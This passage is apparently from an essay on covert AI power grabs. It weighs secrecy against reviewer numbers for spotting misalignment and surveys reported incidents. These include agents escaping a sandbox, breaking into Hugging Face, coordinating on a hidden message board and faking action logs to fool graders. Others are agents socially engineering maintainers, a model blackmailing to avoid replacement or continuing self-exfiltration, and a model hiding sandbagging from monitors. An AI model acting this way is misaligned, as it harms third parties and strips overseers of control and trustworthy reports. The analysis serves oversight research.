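### Plotters who would break the law anyway

Fines will not deter someone who already risks prison for a coup. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law classes as large. Illinois allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), but even that amount is trivial compared with control of a state.

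The laws can still hinder plotters, because reports and audits need people. Somebody has to assess the internal models, somebody has to write the summary for the state, and in Illinois an auditor will compare the company's conduct with its promises. Plotters must either let these people in on the plan or deceive them. With the made-up leak rate used earlier, going from ten insiders to fifteen raises the yearly chance of disclosure from about 21% to about 30%. Deceived people can't reveal a plan they don't know about, but they can ask awkward questions, and a false report is evidence that investigators could find later.

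If safety staff have a duty to report and legal protection when they do, plotters have more reason to keep them away from the real system. Such rules could therefore expose more plots but leave the undetected ones with even less competent review of the AI's alignment. Nobody has measured either effect. The rules don't make the AI in an undetected plot any safer, but they still seem worth having because exposing a plot early can stop it before it endangers anyone.

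Plotters would also learn little from most of the mandatory checks about whether their AI was aligned. A compliance audit establishes whether staff followed procedures, and a quarterly summary repeats what the company already believes. By hiding, plotters would mainly lose voluntary testing by outside evaluators with real access to the models. Honest companies can forgo that too, so how much plotters lose through secrecy depends on how much outside testing the company would otherwise have accepted.

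Unlike a company's chief executive, a president can classify a project, put secrecy terms into federal contracts, or press Congress to override the state laws. The Associated Press reported that Trump would choose the person who oversees the White House Accord, so a president planning a power grab could appoint an ally. State enforcement is harder to control, because state attorneys general do not work for the president. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. A president would probably need Congress or the courts to remove the states' enforcement power permanently, and he would have to ask them in public.

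## What additional reviewers contribute

When plotters exclude a reviewer, the additional flaws they miss are the ones only she would have found. The effect could be large or negligible, depending on how many reviewers remain and how hard the flaws are to see.

Let p be the chance that one reviewer spots a particular flaw. She misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently and all have the same p, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

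1 − (1 − p)^n

The leak formula has the same shape, since it gives the chance that at least one person talks.

Suppose p, each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw, is 5% (an invented figure). Ten reviewers would then find the flaw about 40% of the time, and a hundred would find it more than 99% of the time. An open project with two hundred reviewers could therefore lose half of them and still be almost as likely to find the flaw.

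Having thousands of reviewers matters more when a flaw is harder to find. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, a team of forty finds it 87% of the time, so Kokotajlo's ten thousand outside researchers would add little. If each has a 0.1% chance, the forty find it only 4% of the time, while the ten thousand almost certainly do. Hidden misalignment is probably closer to the 0.1% case, particularly if the system is concealing it.

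### Flaws that nobody in the group can see

The formula assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. In practice, reviewers often share blind spots. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to everyone in the pool of reviewers, and p is 5% for the other half. Ten reviewers would then find about 20% of all flaws on average, and a hundred would find about 50%. Adding more reviewers from that pool can't raise the figure above 50%.

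Reviewers with a different background can improve the chance of finding the flaw. If fifty of the hundred reviewers came from a second pool, whose blind spots were unrelated to those of the first, the group would find the flaw about 71% of the time. Plotters would struggle to recruit such a mixture because they choose people they already know and trust, often from one company, and everyone they choose has the same reason to hope that the AI works.

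The table sets these figures beside the risk of a leak, at the earlier made-up rate of 0.2% per person per month.

| People in the group | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance of finding a given flaw | Chance of finding it if half of all flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 21% | 40% | 20% |
| 30 | 51% | 79% | 39% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 50% |

Each person the plotters add makes them slightly more likely to catch a flaw in the AI, but also slightly more likely to be exposed. To keep the secret for a year and catch a given flaw, they would do best with about 22 people, and would manage both only about 40% of the time. With the shared blind spots, the best size is the same but the chance falls to about 20%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or q for a group of plotters. They also overstate the plotters' chances by counting everyone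 in the group as a reviewer, when some would be busy with other parts of the plan.

If reviewers share blind spots, a plotter gives up less safety by keeping his team small. Going from ten people to a hundred adds about 70 percentage points to the risk of a leak, but if half of all flaws are invisible to all reviewers, it adds only 30 points to the chance of finding a flaw. A plotter who believed that outsiders would miss the same things as his own staff would have a sensible reason to keep them out. He would still run a high risk of misalignment, but secrecy would account for less of it.

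He might also try to use reviewers who know nothing about the plot. An engineer who tests a model for ordinary faults improves the odds of finding a flaw and adds little risk of a leak, because she has no plan to disclose. But she can help only with flaws that exist before anyone tampers with the model, since the plotters can't let her see it once it contains a secret loyalty. Only the plotters could then look for any flaws the tampering introduced. Bringing reviewers into the plot for a short time would still risk a leak, because they would know about it after they left.

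### What software testing shows

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) found that the formula fitted the results of 11 studies well. In these studies, users or specialists looked for features that made a program hard to use. On average, one person had a 31% chance of finding a given problem. At that rate, five people would find about 84% of the problems. But the rate varied from 12% to 58% between sets of results, and at 12%, five people would find less than half.

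Problems can be much harder to find in complicated products. In one of the 11 studies, 15 people tested a suite of office programs and found 145 problems, but 76 of these were each found by only one person, which suggests that many more remained. In a later study of a website by Jared Spool and colleagues, 18 users found fewer than half of the predicted problems, according to *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (SIGCHI Bulletin, 2001). If the formula held there, each user had less than a 4% chance of finding a typical problem. A frontier AI model has far more possible behaviours than a website, so a low p seems a reasonable guess for it too.

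Skill can partly make up for small numbers. Nielsen and Landauer compared three groups who evaluated the same telephone banking service. The estimated chance that one person would find a given problem was 21% for people without special training, 38% for usability specialists, and 58% for specialists who also knew that kind of system. At those rates, three of the best-qualified people would find about as many problems as eleven untrained people. This counts against the claim that small groups miss more. A researcher with a 40% chance of seeing a flaw is about as likely to spot it as a group of ten colleagues with a 5% chance each. A plot that recruited her might lose little by staying small, at least for the kinds of flaw she knows how to look for.

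Studies of usability problems probably exaggerate the value of extra reviewers, because most such problems are visible to at least one person who tries the program. Errors planted in documents are a better test of shared blind spots. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, gave nine teams the same description of a planned system, containing a known number of planted faults. Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, report that the teams, each of three graduate students, found 35% of the faults on average and 78% between them. Nine independent teams that each found 35% should have found 98% between them. The result is about what the formula would give if 22% of the faults were invisible to all the students and each team had a 45% chance of finding any of the others.

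Extra reviewers sometimes contribute nothing. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) followed 88 inspections of new code at the telecommunications company Lucent, each randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers. Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, though both found more than single reviewers. Members of the same team rarely found the same defect when they read the code alone, so shared blind spots were apparently not the cause. The larger teams discarded more of their members' findings in meetings, and Porter and colleagues suspected that some of those findings were real defects.

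Boodoo and colleagues were not persuaded by the advice to use two reviewers. They pointed out that about 80% of the issues raised in the Lucent experiment were not true defects, so the meetings may have been discarding false alarms. In their own study, 16 professional designers inspected the same document separately, and the researchers combined the results into simulated teams. The number of defects found kept rising as teams grew to 15 people, though each added person contributed less than the one before. This is partly because a simulated team never argues anyone out of a correct finding. The Lucent result also rests on only 13 inspections by teams of four.

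Both results could be right. More people notice more things when they work separately, but a meeting can lose much of what they noticed. Boodoo and colleagues cite psychological research on why this happens: people forget ideas while they wait to speak, hold back because they fear a bad reception, or leave the work to others. All three seem likely in a group that works for one powerful plotter, and reviewers may be especially likely to hold back if voicing doubts could make them look disloyal.

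### Tests with human auditors of AI

Researchers have run a few controlled tests in which people look for flaws planted in an AI system or in AI research. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked teams to investigate models with a hidden objective, without telling the teams what it was. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examine a model's internals could recover that objective, but simply asking the model about it failed every time under realistic conditions. In their own work, Lamerton and Roger found that testers with little access to a model mostly miss narrow loyalties planted in it.

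*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest test of how much each extra auditor adds. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 further versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion, which contained 33 deliberate flaws in total. The 25 auditors knew that any project they received had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had 90 minutes for each project, could see the full record of the work, and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

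With partial diagnoses counted as half, a single auditor scored 21.9% on average. The best answers from two auditors scored 33.9%, and the best from all three to six who examined a project scored 47.0%. More auditors helped considerably, but less than the formula predicts. If auditors with that average score were independent, two should score 39%, three 52% and six 77%.

The auditors tended to find the same flaws and miss the same flaws. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but all five missed two other serious flaws. No auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, only about eight would have been missed by everyone. A hundred auditors would probably have found some of the 16, since five auditors will usually miss a flaw that each has only a 5% chance of noticing.

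These figures come from one saboteur, who already knew what an honest experiment would find and whose habits may have been unusually hard or easy to spot. Shenoy and colleagues also think that auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do much better. Auditing research records is also a different task from examining a finished model. The records are still relevant to a covert project in which AI does most of the research, as in Reeves's case, because a misaligned system could corrupt the experiments meant to reveal its misalignment.

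The number of auditors can also give a false impression of how much checking is going on. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make generative AI systems fail in particular ways, and 35 of them never succeeded, with or without an AI assistant. If half of a group of 100 reviewers have no chance of finding a flaw, only the other 50 add to the chance that it is found.

Greater access to a model can help reviewers where adding more people might not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their real abilities during tests. After 160 hours of combined work, the team had judged only one model correctly, having missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. They then received another 80 hours and permission to retrain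 the models. They found the second sandbagging model, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate from a single team how often such audits succeed, but the improvement came from greater access, with no added people. Plotters who have full control of a model can give their few reviewers the highest level of access, an advantage over outside testers who see only the model's answers.

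Several groups, including Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*, are now testing AI systems as auditors. In the sabotage test, the best models did about as well as the people.

### What happens after somebody notices

The formula gives the chance that at least one reviewer finds a flaw. The flaw stays in the system unless someone with the power to fix it believes the reviewer.

False alarms make it harder to act on what additional reviewers report. In the test by Shenoy and colleagues, the suspicion threshold that caught 51% of sabotaged projects also flagged 31% of honest ones. If ten auditors raised false alarms independently at that rate, at least one would flag an honest project about 98% of the time. A leader therefore can't treat every alarm as proof, but he also can't wait for most reviewers to agree, because only one of them may notice a subtle flaw. Even auditors who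 correctly identified a flaw were often unsure of it and listed wrong explanations alongside the right one.

A reviewer who finds something worrying needs time to investigate it, and the work may have to stop while she does. Suppose a hundred reviewers together find a flaw 99% of the time, but their leader acts on only 30% of correct warnings. The flaw then gets fixed about 30% of the time. Ten reviewers who together find it 40% of the time would do better if their warnings always stopped the work until they were resolved. An honest company can give its safety staff the power to stop work, though it may be reluctant to when rivals are close behind. Plotters have further reasons to avoid a delay, since it gives people more time to talk and may let the moment for the power grab pass.

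Independence also matters at this stage, because a reviewer can more easily insist on a pause if her career does not depend on the person she is delaying. The members of a plot all depend on its leader, and they may face prison if it fails. When the FBI ignored Whitehurst, he could take his complaints elsewhere. A plotter who thinks the AI is misaligned, and whose leader won't listen, can get outside help only by revealing the plot and her own part in it.

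## What outsiders have found in frontier models that developers missed

Unlike in a planted-flaw experiment, nobody knows in advance what is wrong with a real frontier model, so the only evidence is the record of who noticed which problems, and when. Since 2025, outsiders have found several serious problems in frontier models before the developers did. Developers have also found serious problems without help. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for two months and let the work continue.

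Some of these outsiders were people an AI system had attacked or tried to deceive. A covert project can turn away testers, but it has less control over who its AI affects.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion. Staff then had to use an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, because the filters on commercial models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. They did not know whose model had carried out the attack.

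In a technical report that August, OpenAI explained that its agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to try to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

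On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity on its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal software server, using it as a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found evidence of an administrator-level takeover of the server. OpenAI took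 the server offline and closed the gaps it knew about. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents built a new board the next day.

According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. The people who received the June alert judged for themselves that the run could continue, and the report doesn't describe anyone overruling a warning. More reviewers of the same kind might not have helped, since the alerts were already arriving. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

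The delay may also have affected the model. The research agents that built the July board had trained while the first board was open. OpenAI does not say they learned the habit there, but that is an obvious suspicion.

OpenAI would probably have discovered the misconduct without Hugging Face's help. The 19 July alert came from activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at that point staff saw no link to the break-in. OpenAI also had better tools that it wasn't using on these runs. When it later ran the automatic review system from its public products on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

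Hugging Face mainly helped OpenAI understand what had happened. It confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server. A covert project whose AI had done the same thing could hardly contact the victim to compare findings, though the victim might still trace the attack back to it.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, locked away the research model and stopped all training and use of it on 25 July. It also announced tighter isolation, broader monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

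### What the investigators added

OpenAI then let in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that works on the risks of misaligned AI. They spent six days at the company and were not paid, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

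METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined largely because they thought it would help the group cheat.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many already believed their task had no solution. The motive matters because hiding the answers better would stop a model from stealing them but would do little to stop it from trying to deceive its grader.

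METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The investigators noticed only small tests, but more extensive fakes would have been harder to spot. A plotter who relies on such records to check that his AI is loyal should find this more alarming than the break-in. METR does not report whether OpenAI had already noticed the tampering. OpenAI used the outside findings in its own analysis. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report because, unlike METR's, it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

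The investigators had planned a two-day visit but needed several visits to get the facts right. On the first two, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. Until the third visit, they had mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for a stage in a project. A single short visit would have produced a less complete and less accurate account.

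Even so, they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where noted.

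There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR acknowledges that the investigators took some time to catch errors these agents made, and that it cannot rule out deliberate deception.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a forum post about the report, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have. METR also wants more access and has asked that outside experts be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

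### Other problems that outside testers found first

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar conduct in its own laboratory later that July. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine.

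AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

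Of the ten runs with misbehavior, nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. If Sol's true rate were one in 35 and the runs were independent, a tester who ran it only ten times would have about a 25% chance of seeing the problem. The runs weren't fully independent, since one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. But a small team with little time for testing could easily have missed the problem in Sol.

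AISI wrote that it had never before seen an agent target real people with such social engineering. The developers can't have been completely surprised, because OpenAI had linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack about a week earlier, and AISI's report also mentions recent incidents at Anthropic. AISI's test added evidence that the problem was not confined to one company's model or test.

The test conditions were partly to blame. AISI had misconfigured some tasks, which made them appear to have no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI noted in its own account that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

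AISI did not notice immediately either. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert, which came from general network security, not from any system monitoring the test. AISI has since tightened internet access, started building real-time monitoring and begun checking old evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Another outside tester, Irregular, discovered a break-in by OpenAI's models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had internet access by mistake and hacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. This looks more like confusion than disloyalty, but officers would want to know about it before relying on such a system to choose its targets.

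### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is the clearest case of an outside test changing the assessment of a model. OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports some of the results. In a test that closely resembled the Hugging Face incident, the rate of misconduct fell from 55.4% with Sol to 0% with Astra. When other agents on a message board gave harmful instructions, Sol complied 52% of the time and Astra never did.

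AISI built its own simulation of that summer's incidents and reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the simulation more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, these included attacks on providers of open-source software.

Astra is also much more capable than Sol, and completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Some of the rise may come from Astra succeeding where Sol would have tried and failed. But greater ability can't explain why OpenAI's tests found no misconduct.

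Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as saying that a fall from a high rate to almost zero suggests "papering over specific problems". On this view, OpenAI trained away the behaviours that had just embarrassed it without fixing whatever caused them. OpenAI's other results fit this view reasonably well. In more realistic work settings, Astra misbehaved between a third and a half as often as Sol, which is a real improvement but far from a fall to zero.

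If Greenblatt is right, an organisation can easily fool itself when the same people design both the training and the tests. A covert project would have few other people to design the tests. AISI's staff wrote their scenario separately, so Astra was less likely to have learned the right answers to it.

OpenAI apparently knew of such findings before the release and went ahead. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, notes that the longer system card (the safety report that comes with a model) described them but the launch announcement did not. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

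### An undisclosed preference for the owner

The nearest real case to a secret loyalty involved Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. Grok 4 was already in use, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which does not name the model. If xAI's explanation is correct, its checks before release either missed the behaviour or failed to stop it.

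This flaw did Musk little obvious harm, and a plotter might even welcome it, which is one reason insiders could overlook something similar. People who work for a leader may see nothing wrong with an AI that defers to him, even though an outsider would notice at once. The plotter should still worry, because a model that accidentally picks up one undisclosed disposition could pick up another that he would like much less.

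### Problems that both sides found

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version publicly or inside the company. The model had tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes some of this as behaviour the testers had not seen in previous models.

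Anthropic says these findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. It mainly blames the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a problem it had not yet corrected. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. The tests also contained artificial details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co. Anthropic still called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

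Anthropic then worked on the obedience problem and released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Using similar scenarios of its own, Anthropic judged that the model now behaved about as well as others on the market. That may well have been right, but the evidence that the fix had worked came only from Anthropic, even though Apollo's warning was the most severe in any of these cases.

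METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 is probably another example. METR had three weeks with the model before release and found that it tried to cheat in about 1–2% of test cases, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says it had been studying this kind of cheating for about a decade, so it may have learned more from METR about how often o3 cheated than about whether it did.

### Problems that developers found first

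Anthropic's own staff found some of the most striking problems with Opus 4. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when its replacement supposedly shared its values. The scenario left it no other way to improve its chances of survival.

They also found that if the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this. Anthropic knew about the tendency before release and added specific measures very late, but the tendency largely remained in the released model. The company relied on its security to prevent an actual escape, and on evidence that the model rarely began such an attempt by itself.

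OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's staff pushed it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. These tests show what Astra can do when asked, and OpenAI reports that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But they also show that reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to catch misbehavior, and both developers and outsiders depend on it. The METR investigation, for example, relied heavily on what agents had written in their private reasoning.

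Developers have big advantages in finding flaws in their own models. They can compare versions during training, look at daily use inside the company and keep testing for months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of old runs for misconduct. Outside testers often see one version for a few weeks. Developers therefore probably find most flaws first, and a well-staffed covert project would keep some of these advantages.

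### What the public record leaves out

Companies often have no duty to disclose flaws they find and fix before release, and testers working under contract may not be free to disclose what they find. Nobody can therefore work out from published cases what share of all flaws outsiders catch. The share is probably smaller than those cases suggest, because government institutes and independent researchers build their reputations on reporting what they find, while developers can fix routine problems without comment.

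Companies also influence how outsiders describe the findings they do publish. METR's investigators write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their concern is much like the soft pressure that Saurous described, and readers can't see what the report would have contained without it.

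Outsiders sometimes find little. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models, one of them a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. The models may have been trustworthy in this respect, or the tests may have failed to elicit sabotage. A second group of outsiders using the same methods would not be able to tell which.

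Outsiders also failed to predict the largest incident. One of the three investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and described the attack as a major warning shot.

None of these cases involves a model secretly pursuing a long-term aim of its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they wrote openly about it in their reasoning. Anthropic looked for hidden goals in Opus 4 and found no evidence of coherent ones. If a model from 2025 or 2026 did have such an aim and concealed it well, outsiders missed it too.

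### How much a closed project would have missed

The cases support only a rough estimate. The last column below is a judgement about what the same developer would have found without outside help, given what its staff already knew.

| Problem | Who found it first | Outsiders' access | Would the developer have found it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board and escape at OpenAI | OpenAI | None at the time | Yes |
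| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own systems | Yes, within days |
| Deception of real people in AISI's test | AISI | Models with cyber filters off | Perhaps later |
| Break-in at a real website | Irregular | Models under test | Unclear |
| Astra's attacks in simulation | AISI | Apparently a pre-release version | Probably not before release |
| Grok 4 consulting Musk's views | Unclear | Model already in use | Apparently not before release |
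| Deception by the early Opus 4 | Both | Early version | Yes |
| Cheating by o3 | Unclear | Three weeks before release | Probably |
| Blackmail and self-copying by Opus 4 | Anthropic | None needed | Yes |
| Astra's ability to evade monitors | OpenAI | None needed | Yes |

On this reading, developers working alone would have found about six of the ten problems, and might have missed the other four or found them late. Dividing the cases differently would change these numbers. Four in ten is probably much too high an estimate of the share of all flaws that developers alone would miss or find late, because many flaws that developers catch never become public.

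The four doubtful problems all appeared outside the developer's own tests, whether in a scenario AISI had written, on a stranger's website, or after release. A developer can write more tests, but they tend to cover faults it already knows about. Ordinary tests do not reveal hidden misalignment, so outsiders probably matter more for finding it than the share of all flaws they find would suggest.

Plotters who start from a model already on the market benefit from whatever outsiders have found in it until they begin to alter it. They would probably be worse at finding flaws in anything they build or change in secret than these companies would have been alone. OpenAI had on-call security staff who knew nothing of any plot and could investigate anything odd, yet they still let the June run continue. A few dozen plotters might well discover, as Anthropic's staff did, that their AI lies under pressure.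 They would be less likely to discover that a fix had worked only on their own tests, and no victim, regulator or rival could safely tell them.

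## Why rulers and plotters choose loyal people over able ones

Review teams of the same size can differ greatly in how many flaws they find, depending on how skilled the reviewers are. An honest company can hire the best reviewers who will take the job, but a plotter also needs reviewers who won't turn him in. If the most skilled candidates aren't the most loyal, he has to give up some skill. Political scientists and economists call this the loyalty-competence tradeoff. They have studied it mostly in dictatorships, where a ruler depends on ministers, generals and secret policemen who could help overthrow him.

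### The dictator and the vizier

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that an able minister is dangerous because he is better at judging when betrayal would benefit him. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the tradeoff between loyalty and competence in autocracies. One of them later wrote in The Moscow Times, in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), that competent people tend to recognise the leader's weaknesses and change sides.

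A simplified version of their game has four steps.

1. The ruler picks a minister. The minister's ability, a, is the chance that he correctly judges how strong an enemy is.
2. An enemy appears and asks the minister to change sides. The enemy is strong with probability s and weak otherwise.
3. The minister forms his judgement, which may be wrong.
4. He stays loyal or betrays the ruler.

If the minister stays loyal, the ruler survives and the minister keeps a job worth w. If he joins a strong enemy, the coup succeeds and he receives a larger reward, R. If he joins a weak one, the coup fails and he is punished with a loss of L.

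A minister who thinks the enemy is weak stays loyal, unless strong enemies are very common. A minister who thinks the enemy is strong has to ask how far he can trust his own judgement. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is right is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a))

and betrayal pays if this chance is greater than

(w + L) / (R + L)

The first expression rises with a, so at some level of ability the minister becomes willing to act on what he sees.

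Suppose the job is worth 2, the reward is 10 and the punishment is a loss of 10 (all made-up figures). The minister betrays the ruler only if he is more than 60% sure that the enemy is strong. If 20% of enemies are strong, a minister who judges correctly 80% of the time can be only 50% sure, so he stays loyal, while one who is right 90% of the time can be 69% sure, so he changes sides.

The ruler loses power 18% of the time with the abler minister, whenever the enemy is strong and the minister sees it, and never with the weaker one. The abler minister may collect more taxes or win more battles, but the ruler should prefer him only if that better work is worth more to the ruler than avoiding an 18% chance of losing office.

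The more danger the ruler is in, the less ability he can afford.

| Chance that an enemy is strong | Ability above which a minister betrays the ruler |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 69% |

A secure ruler can appoint nearly anyone as minister, while a threatened ruler has to settle for a mediocre one. If more than 60% of enemies are strong, even a minister whose judgment is no better than chance will change sides.

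The weaker minister in this game stays with the ruler because he can't tell a good opportunity from a trap, not because he is more devoted than the abler one.

A ruler could try to buy the abler minister's loyalty. With these figures, raising the value of the job from 2 to about 3.9 would be enough. Egorov and Sonin explain that such offers often fail in a dictatorship because nobody can force the ruler to keep his promises once the danger has passed, and because he can punish a traitor only if he survives. Plotters have the same problem, since no court will enforce a promised share of power.

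The Moscow Times article describes the original as a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. The model also leaves out some threats. In newer work that Gehlbach is doing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the ruler's right-hand man can try to seize power himself, and the ruler may do best to have no right-hand man at all. Before AI, a ruler who made that choice had to govern with very little help.

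### What able people can do elsewhere

Subordinates can also be disloyal by doing nothing. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who does a job, such as running economic policy, and also chooses in each period how loyal to be. His choice determines the ruler's chance of survival. An able subordinate expects the next regime to need him too, so he has less reason to take risks for the current one.

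Suppose a subordinate's present job is worth 10 to him, and defending the ruler would raise the ruler's chance of survival by 30 percentage points but bring the subordinate a loss of 1. An able official who could get a job worth 8 under the next regime would gain 0.6 on average from the ruler's better odds, which is less than he would lose, so he stays at home. A mediocre official whose next job would be worth 1 would gain 2.7, so he defends the ruler.

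*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* applies a similar idea to whole armies. Dictators fear competent armies mainly because these armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. But if the rebels are radical enough to threaten everyone in the elite, a competent army will fight for the ruler because it would fall with him.

An AI researcher with no part in a plot can easily leave, because rival companies would readily hire her. Once she has knowingly helped to plant a secret loyalty, she could go to prison if the plot fails. A leader who implicates an able person may therefore give her a strong reason to stay, unless prosecutors offer her immunity. Persuading her to help in the first place is harder.

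### Secret policemen and coup-proofed armies

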